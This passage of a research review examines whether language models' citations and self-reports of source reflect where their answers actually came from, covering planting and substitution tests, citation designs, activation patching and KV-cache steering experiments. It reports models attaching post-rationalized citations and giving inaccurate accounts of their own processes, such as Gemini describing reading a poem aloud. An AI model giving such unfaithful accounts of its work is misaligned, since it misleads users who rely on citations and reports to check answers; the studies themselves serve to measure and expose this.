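| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan measured the effect of training by subtracting the original model's rate from each agent's rate on the same questions. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the original model on any set. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant, and it was not significant under two alternative ways of running or scoring the test.

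The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, where the original rate was about 14%, an improvement of that size would halve the rate. The results therefore make a large improvement unlikely, but training could have reduced the rate by a few points without the experiment detecting it.

Khan and Bhuyan also turned off searching so that every model would receive the same evidence, although the agents had been trained to search over several rounds. Given five fixed passages, Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the models' rates come from partly different questions. The agents might also cite differently when they choose their own passages. The small change in R-Search could come from the training data instead of the rewards, because no comparison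 model was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting probe to training and penalizing an agent whenever its citation follows the planted words. That would probably make agents harder to fool with pasted fragments. But an agent could learn to ignore them while answering from its weights, so the penalty alone would not guarantee faithful citations.

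### Replacing the fact itself

The substitution test of Abbas and colleagues replaces a value in every passage that contains it and tests the answer, whereas the planting probe leaves the supporting passage intact and tests the citation. They tested five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they started with 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with long answers, and retrieved five passages per question. The test only works when a number, usually a year, appears in both the answer and the passages.

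In one case, the passages were altered to date the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. The test counts this as an answer from memory. In another case, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model took that absurd date from them.

| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, share with a citation | Share of answers from the passages with a citation |
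|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

Models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a passage for nearly all of their answers, whether or not the answer came from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence of where the answer came from. The two smallest models often omitted citations for both kinds of answer.

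Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, although most of the evidence comes from comparing the two smallest models with the largest. The 3B and 7B models did so at almost the same rate. Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory about twice as often as the similarly sized Qwen model, so size was not the only factor.

One likely reason for the trend is that larger models know more. Abbas and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages, which makes it possible to compare removal and substitution on the same claims:

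| | Followed the false value | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the original value without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

The model kept the original value for 13.2% of the claims it already knew and 2.9% of the others, so it usually followed the altered passage even when it knew the original value. About half of the 425 claims (220) did not need the passages, judging by what the model could answer when they were removed. When altered passages were substituted, only 35 of the 425 (8%) came from memory. In this experiment, a substitution test would therefore trace to the document most of the claims that a removal test would classify as independent of it.

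### How the test affects the result

The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

With large changes, the test partly measures whether the model rejects implausible documents, which users often want it to do. Abbas and colleagues consider the smallest change the best guide to where answers normally come from. The difference between the two models nearly disappears with the largest change, so the effect of model size also depends on how large the change is.

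Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt contained more worked examples. The rate was 5.4% with no examples, 8.2% with two (the number in the main experiment), and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite, which gives it more claims to get wrong. That would explain a larger number of claims from memory, but not a larger share. Changing the number of retrieved passages from one to ten had no significant effect.

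An early version of the test had a more serious flaw. Abbas and colleagues had replaced the value in the text of each passage but not in its title. A passage could contain "2029" under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that answered "2016" from the title would seem to be answering from memory. They discovered this when people who could not see the automatic labels disagreed with 18 of the 97. In 15 of these cases, the cause was the original value left in a title.

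Abbas and colleagues then changed the titles too and dropped cases where the question contained the value. On ASQA, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On QAMPARI, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, though the corrected figure is based on only 3 of 124 claims. Before the correction, all the measured rates were between 12% and 22%, and they had at first taken this agreement as a sign that the result was reliable.

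### Models that notice the change

Sometimes a model reported the false value but also objected to it. When the altered passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen2.5-14B gave that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as an objection if it contained both the true and the false value and questioned the source. Qwen2.5-14B objected in 140 of its records (25.7%), Llama-3.1-8B in five, Qwen2.5-7B in one, and the smaller models in none.

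The researchers wrote their list of objecting phrases after reading the 14-billion-parameter model's answers, so the list might miss objections that other models word differently. They also checked the answers that the test had left undecided for both values, whatever the wording. Both appeared in 58% of these answers from the 14-billion-parameter model and 16% from the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the difference is real. The larger model still objected in 7.9% of records when the dates were off by just two to five years, so its objections were not limited to absurd dates.

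These answers don't fit well into either category. The model took the false value from the passages, but it had to draw on its weights to recognize the value as doubtful. In the main results, Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human judges tended to disagree with that classification. Three people labeled 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict differed from the automatic label on 20. In 15 of those 20, the answer followed the passage while objecting to it, and the judges labeled it as coming from memory.

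### Why the percentages can't be compared

The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A model that always copies its answer from the passages, but then cites whichever passage shares the most words with that answer, would do badly on the planting probe and perfectly on the substitution test. A model that always answers from its weights and then carefully cites a passage that supports the answer would do well on the planting probe but fail the substitution test every time.

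For Qwen2.5-7B on QAMPARI, planted words moved 9.1% of citations, but the model answered from memory in only 2.4% of the claims in the substitution test. The two studies also used different prompts and different selections of claims, so the tests alone don't explain the gap. The 57% for Command R+ also differs because that model could cite several passages for one phrase, and the count excluded answers in which the phrase had disappeared. The 11.0% for Google's summaries measures only support, so it belongs in a separate category.

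None of the three studies that altered passages tested the newest closed models. Abbas and colleagues explain that their detection methods need token probabilities, which those models don't provide. But the substitution and planting tests need only the model's answers, so researchers could run them on a closed model by supplying the passages themselves. This would be harder with an assistant that searches the live web, because researchers would have to control its search results. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results give little basis for predicting what larger models would do. Larger models may have stored more facts and so answer from memory more often. They may also detect altered passages more often, in which case the substitution test would mainly measure how they respond to a document that looks altered.

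## How a model decides to attach a citation

When a system produces a citation affects what readers can learn from it about the answer's origin. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three designs: the model writes citations along with the answer, the model selects evidence first and writes the answer from it, or another component matches the finished answer to documents. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the methods that cite external text retrieve it before the model writes, and 18% look for it only afterwards.

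### Citing during, before or after the answer

A model that writes its own citations generates a marker such as "[2]" the same way it generates any other token. The marker usually follows the claim, so the context already contains both the documents and the claim. The process that produced the claim may also produce the marker, or the model may compare the finished claim with the documents and pick a match. The citation alone doesn't show which of these led the model to cite that passage.

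Models are good at citing the documents an answer depends on when one document is enough. Buchmann and Gurevych gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each and, looking only at correct answers, measured what share of the necessary documents the models cited. Llama-3.1-8B cited 99.6% of them when a single document contained the answer word for word, but only 54.3% on MuSiQue, where each question links two to four facts. The best model, GPT-5.2, dropped from 100% to 87.0%. One question was when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another dates a coup in Kinshasa to March 28, 2004. On questions like this, models tended to cite the document that contained the answer and omit the others needed to find it.

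The benchmark counts such an omission as a failure even if the model had already stored the fact that Kinshasa is the capital, because the citations are meant to help readers check the answer. But the shorter citation could be a more accurate record of where the answer came from.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) has the model select its sources before writing. The model copies relevant passages from the documents, sorts them into one group for each planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group, which becomes the citation. On questions with long answers, an entailment model found support for 89.3% of the sentences in the most successful version, compared with 49.8% when the model wrote citations along with the answer. The cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, down from 2,153. On summaries of several documents, though, writing citations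 along with the text had the higher support rate, at 88.7% compared with 79.5% for the better version of the new method.

Because the model selects a passage before writing the sentence that cites it, it can't choose the passage to fit words it has already written. But it might select a passage because it matches an answer stored in its weights. When it writes the sentence, its context also includes its earlier sentences and the text around the selected passages, and either could supply a detail. Selecting evidence first therefore makes post-rationalization harder but doesn't guarantee that the citation is faithful.

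When another component adds citations to a finished answer, a cited passage can be the answer's source only if it was in the model's context. Even then, comparing the texts can't establish whether the model used the passage.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared adding citations after the answer is written with adding them during writing, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of open questions, the most advanced method of citing afterwards included 75% of the reference citations, compared with 37% for the most advanced method of citing during writing. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. That is reasonable advice for a reader who wants passages to check, but they measured only whether the citations were the expected ones and supported the claims.

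Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes two citation modes. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes its answer and then adds the citations. In the "fast" mode, it writes them inline. The names refer to how precisely the citations line up with parts of the answer, so the accurate mode isn't necessarily better at identifying the source. According to Cohere, inline citations appear at the exact moment the model uses a piece of external context, but their timing can't show that the model used the passage.

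### Pointers to passages

Some interfaces at least guarantee that the cited passage exists. Anthropic's *Citations* describes an interface that splits each document into sentences and returns answers with locations attached. In its example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the user asks for both colors. The interface returns the answer "green" with the document's number, the character range 0 to 20 and the text of the first sentence. The model writes its citations in a standard format, and software converts them into locations and quoted text. Anthropic stated in a May 2026 version of the page that this guarantees valid pointers to the documents.

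A valid pointer means the cited document exists, but the cited sentence may not support the claim, or the model may not have needed it. For example, any capable model could answer "green" without the document.

The interface can also leave out a source. Developers may attach a title and background information to a document. The model can read these but the interface cannot cite them, so an answer that came from the title would have a citation to something else or none at all. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) found that information about a document can change how models attribute their answers.

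### Marking claims from the model's own knowledge

None of these formats has a label for a claim that came from the weights. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to label such claims. The model first reviews the documents and its own knowledge. It then lists references, which are either extracts from the documents or statements recalled from its weights, and writes an answer that cites them. Each recalled statement comes with a confidence score.

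In one example, the model must name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A document places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. The model adds "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam" as an internal reference, with a confidence of 0.8, and cites both references for its answer. Unlike a choice between "context" and "knowledge", this format can describe an answer that draws on both.

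To set the confidence scores for training, Shen and colleagues had the model write several documents from memory and calculated the share that contained the correct answer. If four out of five did, the score was 0.8. The score therefore estimates whether the reference is true, not whether the claim came from the weights.

Shen and colleagues also used an entailment model to check whether the references supported the answers. When the documents contained the answer and the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B also knew it, internal references supported 85.8% of the statements that cited them, and documents supported 67.6%. Most of the other methods showed a similar pattern, which the researchers take to mean that models cite internal knowledge more faithfully. But the model writes its own internal references and can word them to match the answer, so a made-up reference would pass the test.

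The "internal" label can also be false. Shen and colleagues looked at questions whose answers were in the documents but which the model had failed to answer from memory. An internal reference that contains the answer to such a question probably came from a document. With prompting alone, 14.3% of the internal references from Llama-3.1-8B contained the answer, and training reduced the figure to 5.4%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it fell only from 11.1% to 10.5%. Shen and colleagues chose not to penalize these false labels, because a good paraphrase of a document could still help users.

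### From a matching name to a bracket

Van Dort and Heuss studied what makes a model write a citation by examining the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about single facts. They ran each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." and the irrelevant one was a sentence with the same structure about something else, for example "Ottawa is the capital of Canada." They instructed the model to cite the document as [1] if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

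The prompt also started the answer with "The capital of Uganda is". After the model adds "Kampala", the next token shows whether it will cite. An opening bracket starts a citation, while a full stop ends the sentence without one. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the logit of the full stop from that of the bracket, then used activation patching to find the components that caused the difference between the two runs. They kept only questions that fit one sentence template and for which the model clearly preferred the bracket in one run and the full stop in the other.

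Suppose the bracket is 5 above the full stop with the relevant document (the clean run) and 3 below it with the irrelevant one (the corrupted run). Copying one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run brings the bracket to 1 below. The patching score is then

(−1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25

The head restored a quarter of the difference, but the full stop still has the higher logit, so the model wouldn't cite. If copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the bracket's lead from 5 to 0, it has removed 5/8, or about 63%, of the difference.

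Van Dort and Heuss describe a three-stage process that begins with the name shared by the document and the question. The MLP in the model's first layer adds information to the vector at "Uganda" in the document, which then affects the activation at "Uganda" in the question. Copying this second activation from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question has the same wording in both runs, so the activation must carry information about the document. Van Dort and Heuss interpret it as a mark that the document mentions the same entity.

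Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 each contribute a little to the decision to cite. Restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30% of the difference, but corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60%. Citing is easy to disrupt but hard to induce, as one would expect if it required several components at once. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that these components perform separate checks, though the patching results don't show what each one checks.

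The model combines the signals at the last token of the answer, here the end of "Kampala". Components such as the MLP in layer 16 and an attention head in layer 24 then make the bracket more likely than the full stop as the next token.

Van Dort and Heuss call name matching a shallow heuristic, which would fit how a few planted words could redirect citations in Khan and Bhuyan's tests. But Van Dort and Heuss's document pairs don't show how shallow it is, because the relevant document names Uganda and gives its capital, while the irrelevant one does neither. A document such as "Uganda borders Kenya" would separate these two factors. If the model cited that sentence for "Kampala", a matching name would be enough to trigger a citation.

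### Strengthening and weakening the components

If these components control citing, scaling their outputs should change how often the model cites. Van Dort and Heuss selected components by their patching scores and multiplied their outputs by a fixed factor:

| Problem | Minimum score | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citations on PopQA | 0.10 | 1.2 | Over 90% restored |
| Spurious citations on PopQA | 0.20 | 0.6 | 9 of 13 suppressed |
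| Citing the right set of documents on HotpotQA | 0.10 | 1.2 | Success rate rose from 0.001 to 0.024 |

On PopQA, restoring citations had a negligible effect on the answers, and suppressing them made the answers slightly less accurate. The result for spurious citations is imprecise because there were only 13.

Across the full set of PopQA questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations when the document was relevant, but also slightly more spurious ones when it wasn't. Weakening them reduced both. The components therefore seem to affect how readily the model cites more than how well it distinguishes relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A factor of 1.1 gave the best balance between correct and spurious citations.

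The HotpotQA test used 6,808 questions that require several documents, and a citation counted only if the model cited all the necessary documents and no others. Success rose more than twentyfold but was still below 3%. Some citations failed only because of their format, such as "from Document 1" instead of brackets. Buchmann and Gurevych showed the same model three examples of how to cite and gave credit for partial success, and it cited over half of the necessary documents on MuSiQue. The low rates on HotpotQA therefore probably reflect the prompt and the strict scoring as well as the model's ability.

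### Whether citing runs in parallel to answering

Van Dort and Heuss argue that a citation can come from a process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer. The model would then cite a document because it matches the question, regardless of where the answer came from.

Their main evidence is that the activation at the answer token, "Kampala", was not one of the strongest influences on the bracket. It should have been if the citation depended on the model having taken "Kampala" from the document. But they also found a cluster of effects at that token, and they describe a correct answer token as necessary but not sufficient for a citation. These findings are compatible if the position mostly collects signals from elsewhere, which it has to do anyway because the model computes the next token from the activation at the last position.

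The answer's weak influence is also less informative than it seems, because patching detects only differences between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them reveals components that distinguish the two people, but not components that respond to political leaders in general. Similarly, if the model writes "Kampala" with either document, patching a component that responds to this answer the same way both times would not change the score, even if the citation depended on that component.

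The components involved in citing may not be completely separate from those that help the model use its documents. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the citing components on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%.

A finding by Buchmann and Gurevych weakly supports the parallel account. If models cited only what they took from documents, they should cite less completely when they already know the facts. But having the relevant information in the training data had effects that varied between models on two question sets, and it clearly improved citation on MuSiQue. The support is weak because the prompts asked for citations, and the models may have read the documents even when they knew the answer.

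The evidence shows that a match between document and question influences whether the model cites, but it does not show that citing is independent of answering. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced "Kampala". A more direct test would keep the relevant document and change only the source of the answer, for instance by masking retrieval heads so that the model has to recall "Kampala" from its weights. If the model still added the bracket, the citation would not depend on copying the answer from the document.

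### How far the result extends

The measure compares only two tokens. A component can raise the score by favoring the bracket or by suppressing the full stop, and van Dort and Heuss can't always tell which. The measure also misses citations in other forms, such as "from Document 1".

Patching shows which components matter, but not which ones pass information to each other. A plausible explanation connecting the results is that a mark travels from the document to the question, through the middle layers and on to the answer. Path patching could test this by letting a change reach only one later component at a time.

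Their detailed analysis also covers just one model, reading single-sentence documents that closely match the wording of the question. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and a smaller one under more realistic conditions, where the models wrote reports from up to 15 documents. The researchers measured the models' activity at the number inside each citation. When the cited document supported the claim, the MLP layers tended to make larger changes to the residual stream, and the models attended more to the first token of the text. The researchers suggest that stored knowledge was confirming what the document said, but the size of a change doesn't show what information it contains.

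Their best detector of unsupported citations reached an AUROC of 0.737. About a third of the citations it flagged in the larger model's reports were unsupported, compared with 19% of that model's citations overall. The labels record only whether the cited source supports the claim, so the detector can't identify post-rationalized citations.

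## What a model consults when asked where its answer came from

When a user asks a model where its answer came from, the model may compare the answer with the document at that moment, or it may rely on information retained from producing the answer. Psychologists have studied how people answer the similar question of how they know a fact.

### How people identify the source of a memory

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, describe how people judge where a memory came from, for example whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. According to an encyclopedia entry by Johnson and Mitchell, also titled *Source Monitoring*, a memory usually has no label of its source, so people infer the source from the memory's features. Memories of imagined events tend to contain less detail about sights, times and places than memories of real events, and more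 about the effort of imagining. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to radio instead of television.

These features are only a rough guide, because some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, people often remember hearing that he broke it. They infer that it broke, then mistake the inference for something they heard. Johnson and Mitchell stress that the same mechanisms produce right and wrong judgments about sources. Most of these judgments are fast, but people check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank at a party might, on checking, recall that Frank was out of town that day.

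People can also name a source without remembering anything about it. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This inference is reliable as long as newspapers print what readers expect of them.

Stored labels may still play some part. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* proposes that people sometimes tag an event as expected or surprising and can recall the tag without the details. But the tag records only how surprising the event was, so the person would still have to infer where the memory came from.

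By analogy, a model's source report is inferential if the model combines cues that don't specify the source with assumptions about which sources usually go with those cues. For example, a model might reply "context" because the document is about the capital of France and relevant documents usually supply the answer. Alternatively, the model could read the report from a label, an internal state that specifies which source it used. The analogy concerns only how the judgment works, so it doesn't require the model to experience anything.

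### When a report counts as introspection

A model's report about an internal process can be true by luck or habit. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious.

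Comșa and Shanahan's two examples use Google's Gemini models. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it wrote the poem. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They conclude that the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. This setting controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and the model has no direct access to it. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept these reports as introspection because the temperature affected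 the sentence, which then affected the report, although the model didn't always judge correctly.

Anyone who read those sentences could have made the same guess. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore considers the criterion too weak and adds that the state must not influence the report through the model's own output. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the state internally as its own before reporting it, but the experiments provide only indirect evidence of that.

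The stricter criterion matters for source reports because a reader of the conversation can also check whether the answer matches the document. If the model only makes that same check, its report tells the reader nothing they couldn't work out themselves. A model that always replies "context" when a document agrees with its answer would fail even the weaker criterion, because it would give the same reply however it had produced the answer.

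One of Lindsey's experiments shows how to test whether a model uses earlier internal states. The experimenter gave a Claude model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply (a prefill) with a random word unrelated to the sentence, such as "bread". When the experimenter asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model typically called it an accident. It could have concluded this by rereading the conversation and estimating what it would have said, or by consulting what it had computed before the word appeared.

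Lindsey prefilled a model's response with the word "bread" and added a vector for "bread" to the activations at positions before the prefill. The model then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the prefill didn't have a similar effect. The visible text was the same in each case, so the model's reply depended partly on earlier activations. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested. However, the model had not written "bread" itself, and the vector was artificial.

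### What could produce a source report

Afendulev and colleagues used answers that the models had produced themselves and cached vectors from normal runs. They compared three explanations of the source report, each of which predicts that a different change should affect it:

| Explanation | How the model arrives at the report | What should change the report |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | It compares its answer with the document in the context | Changing the document after the answer |
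| Knowledge check | It judges whether the answer fits its parametric knowledge | Changing the answer |
| Source trace | It uses state left in the KV cache during answering | Replacing that state |

The normal runs are already evidence that the knowledge check isn't the full explanation. The answer "Paris" fits the models' knowledge equally well whether the document is about Paris or Ottawa, but the models' reports differ between the two cases.

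The researchers started with 155 facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and painters. They tested four models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, a model read the document and answered, and the researchers edited its KV cache and then asked for the source. They recorded whichever label, "context" or "knowledge", the model gave the higher probability. When the model wrote a one-word reply instead, the reply matched this label at least 99.6% of the time.

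### Changing the document after the answer

In the first test, the model had read "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then either deleted the document's keys and values from the cache or replaced them with those of the sentence about Ottawa. They left the cached vectors for the question and answer unchanged. If the model re-read the document to find the source of its answer, it would no longer find "Tokyo" and should report "knowledge".

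All four models reported "context" every time. In the reverse test, after a model had answered "Paris" with the Ottawa sentence in the context, the researchers replaced that sentence with "The capital of France is Paris", and the model still reported "knowledge". It could quote the new document when asked, so it had access to the change, but its report did not reflect it.

Replacement is a cleaner test than deletion. When Afendulev and colleagues deleted the document and asked Qwen3-32B to repeat it, the model produced the missing sentence in 26.2% of cases. They attribute this to the model reconstructing the sentence from its own answer.

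These results rule out a new comparison between the answer and the document. But the cached vectors of the question and answer may already contain information about the document, so the model could have made that comparison while producing the answer and stored the result.

### Copying the cache from another run

To test for a source trace, Afendulev and colleagues paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. In one run, the model read a sentence about Paris, answered "Paris" and reported "context" as its source. In the other, it read a sentence about snow, answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge". They copied the cached keys and values of the question and answer from the first run (the donor) into the second (the recipient), which kept its document about snow.

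The recipient's report changed to "context". Copying in the opposite direction changed the report to "knowledge", even though the model had the Paris document in its context. In all four models, every eligible report matched the donor's, whether the alternative was the snow sentence or the Ottawa sentence. Reinserting a run's own cache, or copying from a run with the same kind of document, changed no reports.

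This is the best evidence for a source trace. The model's judgment changed after the copy even though the words in the recipient's conversation stayed the same, so the judgment depended on state that the transcript does not show.

Copying only the question's cached vectors changed 75–100% of reports on three of the models, while copying only the answer's changed 0–3%. On OLMo-3.1-32B, the effect of the question depended on the direction of copying. When the donor had the Paris document and the recipient had the Ottawa one, copying the question changed 30% of reports and copying the answer changed none, but copying both changed all of them, so the two parts sometimes have a larger effect together than separately.

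Copying only the question's vectors also let the researchers test whether a model would report a false source. They kept "Tokyo" in both the document and the answer, and copied the question's vectors from a run with the sentence about snow. Qwen3-8B then reported "knowledge" in 97.2% of cases, even though it could still read "Tokyo" in the document when asked. OLMo-3-7B did so in 83.3% of cases and OLMo-3.1-32B in 68.3%, but Qwen3-32B in only 25.8%. Neither re-reading the document nor checking the answer against the model's knowledge would have produced these false reports.

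### Steering the report

Copying the whole cache transfers everything that differs between two runs. To find the part that matters for the report, Afendulev and colleagues computed steering directions in the two smaller models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. They took the average difference between the value vectors in runs with a true document and runs with an irrelevant fact, separately for the question and the answer. With *ℓ* for the layer, *s* for the part of the conversation (question or answer) and V̄ for the average value vector over that part, the direction is

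d(*ℓ*, *s*) = mean over facts of [V̄_true(*ℓ*, *s*) − V̄_irrelevant(*ℓ*, *s*)]

and steering changes each value vector *V* in that layer and part to

V′ = V ± α · d(*ℓ*, *s*)

Adding the direction pushes the cache toward that of a run with a supporting document, and subtracting it does the opposite. With α = 1, the push is as large as the average difference between the two kinds of run. The researchers steered only after the model had finished its answer, so the answer could not change. This table shows how often the report changed:

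| Document in the context | Report steered toward | α = 1 (OLMo / Qwen) | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (Ottawa) | context | 42.6% / 4.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Neutral (snow) | context | 12.8% / 0% | 88.5% / 2.4% | 100% / 100% |
| False (Tokyo) | knowledge | 0% / 12.5% | 60.5% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| True (Paris) | knowledge | 0% / 0% | 46.6% / 96.6% | 98.9% / 100% |

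Random directions of the same length changed at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. The steering also left the models' access to the text intact where the researchers checked. With the Tokyo document and α = 3, both models reported "knowledge" every time, but they could still repeat their answer, quote the document and name its city.

The directions worked on kinds of facts that weren't used to compute them, whereas the authority direction that Shih and colleagues computed from colors had little effect on materials. In one version, the researchers computed the directions from capitals, continents, languages and chemical symbols, then tested them on authors, painters, composers and inventors. However, both sets of facts used the same sentence template, so the transfer shows that the directions don't depend on a particular fact but is weaker evidence that they would work on other kinds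 of text.

Steering at α = 3 applies three times the average natural difference, while steering at α = 1 often had no effect. The steering results therefore don't show that, in normal runs, the model uses these directions to report where its answer came from.

### Which part of the cache carries the report

To address this, Afendulev and colleagues returned to copying between runs, which uses values that occur naturally. They copied the donor's whole question-and-answer cache, then restored only the recipient's component along the fitted directions. They call this a clamp. For a value vector it is

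v_clamp = v_D − (v_D · u)u + (v_R · u)u

where v_D and v_R are the donor's and recipient's vectors and *u* is the fitted direction, scaled to length one. The second term removes the donor's component along *u*, and the third puts the recipient's back.

In a simple example, vectors have two entries and *u* points along the first. If the donor's vector is (5, 2) and the recipient's is (1, 3), the clamped vector is (1, 2), which is the donor's vector with its component along *u* replaced by the recipient's. Swapping the roles gives (5, 3), the recipient's vector with its component along *u* replaced by the donor's. If this component determines the report, the clamp should stop the report from following the donor, and the swapped version should be enough to make it follow.

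The researchers computed similar directions for the keys. They rotated each key toward the required component without changing its length, because earlier experiments that simply added to the keys had changed reports even with random directions. These are the shares of reports that changed, over pairs of runs with a true and an irrelevant fact:

| Edit to the recipient's cache | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
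|---|---|---|
| Copy everything from the donor | 100% | 100% |
| Copy everything, then restore the recipient's fitted components | 1.1% | 0% |
| Copy everything, then restore other components of similar size | 100% | 94.7% |
| Copy only the donor's fitted components | 97.9% | 100% |
| Copy only other components of similar size | 0% | 2.6% |

For comparison, the researchers chose other components that accounted for at least as much of the difference between two runs in the data used for fitting. A random direction would have been too easy a control because it would contain almost none of that difference. Restoring the comparison components rarely stopped the report from following the donor, so the effect depends on which part of the difference the researchers copied as well as on its size.

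The fitted directions accounted for less than half of the total difference between runs (in Qwen, 15.7% in the values and 36.2% in the keys, measured by squared length). They still contained almost everything that affected the model's report of where its answer came from.

Keys and values contributed unequally. Copying all the values without the keys always produced a "context" report, but changed "context" to "knowledge" only 10.6% of the time in OLMo and 47.4% in Qwen. Reliably changing "context" to "knowledge" required copying both keys and values. Afendulev and colleagues leave open why the two directions of change differ.

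### Steering while the model answers

The same value directions also influence where the answer comes from. Afendulev and colleagues applied them at α = 2 while the model read the question and wrote its answer. The Tokyo document was in the context, so the answer itself showed which source it came from.

They made the test harder by giving instructions that opposed the steering. When they steered toward memory, they told the model to use the document. When they steered toward the document, they warned that it might contain errors and told the model to prefer its own knowledge. They included only cases where the unsteered model answered from the source they were steering away from.

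| Steered toward | Model | Answer switched | Switched with random directions | Answer named neither value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| Memory | Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Document | OLMo-3-7B | 85.3% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Document | Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 3.2% | 0% |

In three of the four rows, random directions had little effect. When the researchers steered OLMo toward the document, random directions switched almost a quarter of the answers, so part of that 85.3% may reflect how easily any disturbance changes OLMo's choice. The fitted direction still switched 3.6 times as many answers as random directions did.

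The researchers also steered the residual stream at a single layer, using a direction computed separately. On Qwen, this switched 75.6% of answers toward memory and 98% toward the document, more than steering the values did. On OLMo, it switched fewer answers than steering the values did. Steering the values is therefore not always the most effective way to influence whether a model answers from the document or from memory.

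The researchers fitted the directions only on runs where the answer was the same with either document, but found that these directions affected both the model's report of its source and its choice of source. The report therefore draws on state related to answering, and a habit of replying "context" would not explain the result.

### A record that evidence was available, or that the model used it

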